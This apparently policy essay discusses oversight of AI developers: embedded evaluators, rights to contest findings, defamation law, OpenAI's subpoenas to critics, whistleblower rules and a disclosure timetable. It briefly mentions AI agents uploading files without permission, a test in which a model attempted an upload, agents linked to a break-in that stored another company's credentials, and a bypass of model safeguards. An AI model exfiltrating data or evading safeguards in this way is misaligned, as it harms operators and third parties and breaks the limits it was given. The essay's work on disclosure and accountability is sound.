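OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

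Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also weakens an employee's account of something that left no written record.

The choice of evaluator matters as much as the contract. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wants to exclude firms that do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. The Decoder describes rules Anthropic itself has proposed, which would assign evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. The rules would also require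 an evaluator to have no financial ties to the developer, a requirement Accenture seems not to meet.

### Should developers have an enforceable right to contest findings?

A developer also needs some protection, especially when the accuser is a government. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

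Anthropic could complain in public, but it had no detailed finding to contest. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence for stopping a system, and leaves legislators to design the rules for contesting such a decision. A developer in Anthropic's position should have the same rights to the evidence and to court review as a provider facing a fine under the EU's AI Act.

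An enforceable right of reply is harder to establish against private critics. A French law of 1881 requires newspapers to print a reply from anyone they name. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a similar Florida law for political candidates in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), because it interfered with editors' freedom to decide what to print. An American law that made researchers publish a developer's reply would probably face the same objection.

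Contracts can achieve much of this without a new law. An evaluator that accepts inside access could promise to publish the developer's reply, up to a set length, and the developer could promise not to block the report. Outside researchers could voluntarily publish replies too. The right should cover a reply and a reasoned answer to new evidence. It should not let the developer postpone publication until it is satisfied, because that would amount to a veto.

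### The accuser's exposure

Accusers take risks too, and a procedure that protects only developers will discourage true allegations. In England, a company suing for defamation must show serious financial loss, but the critic must then prove that the statement was substantially true or establish another defence. One such defence is publication in the public interest, which is easier to establish if the critic asked for the company's side before publishing. In the United States, the company generally has to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false. If the company counts as a public figure, it must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

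#### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can pressure critics without suing them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI asked Encode's Nathan Calvin for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston said the Midas Project had to hand over all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

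Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to find out whether competitors were backing its critics. He said that Encode had supported Musk's side in that case and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but publicly objected to the tactic, and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

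Kwon's explanation justifies asking who funded the two groups. An accuser's interests matter, as they do with Cohere, and Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit. The explanation is much less convincing as a reason to request messages to lawmakers about SB 53. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI intended to intimidate the groups. But the burden on a small nonprofit is the same either way, and a journalist's source may stop talking if OpenAI could obtain the messages. OpenAI could have asked about funding first, and requested documents only if it had reason to doubt the answer.

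#### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 gives stronger protection to employees of advanced AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but the report doesn't have to turn out to be true.

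If a developer dismisses such an employee, she must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose the judge finds that the report contributed but thinks it 60% likely that the developer would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. The developer loses because 60% is well below the clear and convincing standard. On the same finding, she would lose if she had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report.

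This rule is reasonable because the developer has the personnel records and knows why it acted. It applies only to the retaliation claim, so a judge could protect the employee without finding that the model was dangerous. It would not have helped Encode or the Midas Project, whose staff don't work for OpenAI, and it doesn't protect an employee who takes her concerns only to a journalist.

### A timetable for a disputed allegation

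Waiting for a developer's reply is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, the developer's comments would catch half of such errors, and publishing a false finding does €10 million of harm. Asking for comments then prevents an expected €1 million of harm. But if the finding is true (80%), a 28-day delay harms users. At €20,000 a day, the expected harm from delay is about €450,000, so waiting is better. At €200,000 a day, it is about €4.5 million, and the investigator should warn people at once. The figures are invented, but they show why one deadline can't suit every case.

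The following timetable would suit an outside researcher who finds that an agent sometimes uploads files without permission, when nobody is in immediate danger.

| Day | Investigator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the draft, the supporting traces and the test details, and asks the developer to preserve its records | Names a contact and preserves the records |
| 3 | Corrects any obvious mistake | Reports basic errors, such as a wrong model version |
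| 14 | Receives the reply | Sends its reply and supporting records |
| 15–23 | Checks the reply, repeats tests if necessary and returns any changed passages | Answers questions |
| 26 | Settles the final text | Reports remaining factual errors and requests specific redactions |
| 28 | Publishes the finding with the developer's reply, and lists redactions and important changes made at its request | May publish a longer response |
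| 60 | Corrects the finding or explains why it stands | May submit new evidence before this date |

Fourteen days is enough to search logs and run many tests. OpenAI could hardly have done that in the one day it spent on the first Hugging Face draft. The investigator could grant one extension of up to 14 days if the developer has already handed over useful records and can say what it still needs to check. If the developer doesn't reply, the investigator should publish on day 28 and state when it asked for comment. Other companies in the report, such as a victim of the attack, should also get the passages about them on day 0.

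The list of changes is the main protection against pressure, because a developer will be less likely to argue for gentler wording if readers will learn that it asked. The investigator should not change a conclusion without new evidence or a better argument.

Some investigations take more than four weeks. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident's causes could take weeks or months, while a narrower first report could provide the basic facts sooner. If there are two reports, the timetable would apply to each separately.

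When harm is continuing, or likely to happen before day 28, the investigator should phone the developer and publish a warning within 24 hours, even if the developer has not replied. No warning is needed if the developer shows within that time that the finding is mistaken. Software researchers already shorten their deadlines this way. Google's Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting it.

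An urgent warning should describe what happened, how sure the investigator is and what users can do about it, but leave out details that would help an attacker. It should not assign a cause or blame anyone until the developer has had its 14 days. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it might say that one test recorded an attempted upload, that the cause was unknown and that operators should block unapproved connections. Hugging Face did something similar on 16 July, when it disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Together they worked out whose agents were responsible.
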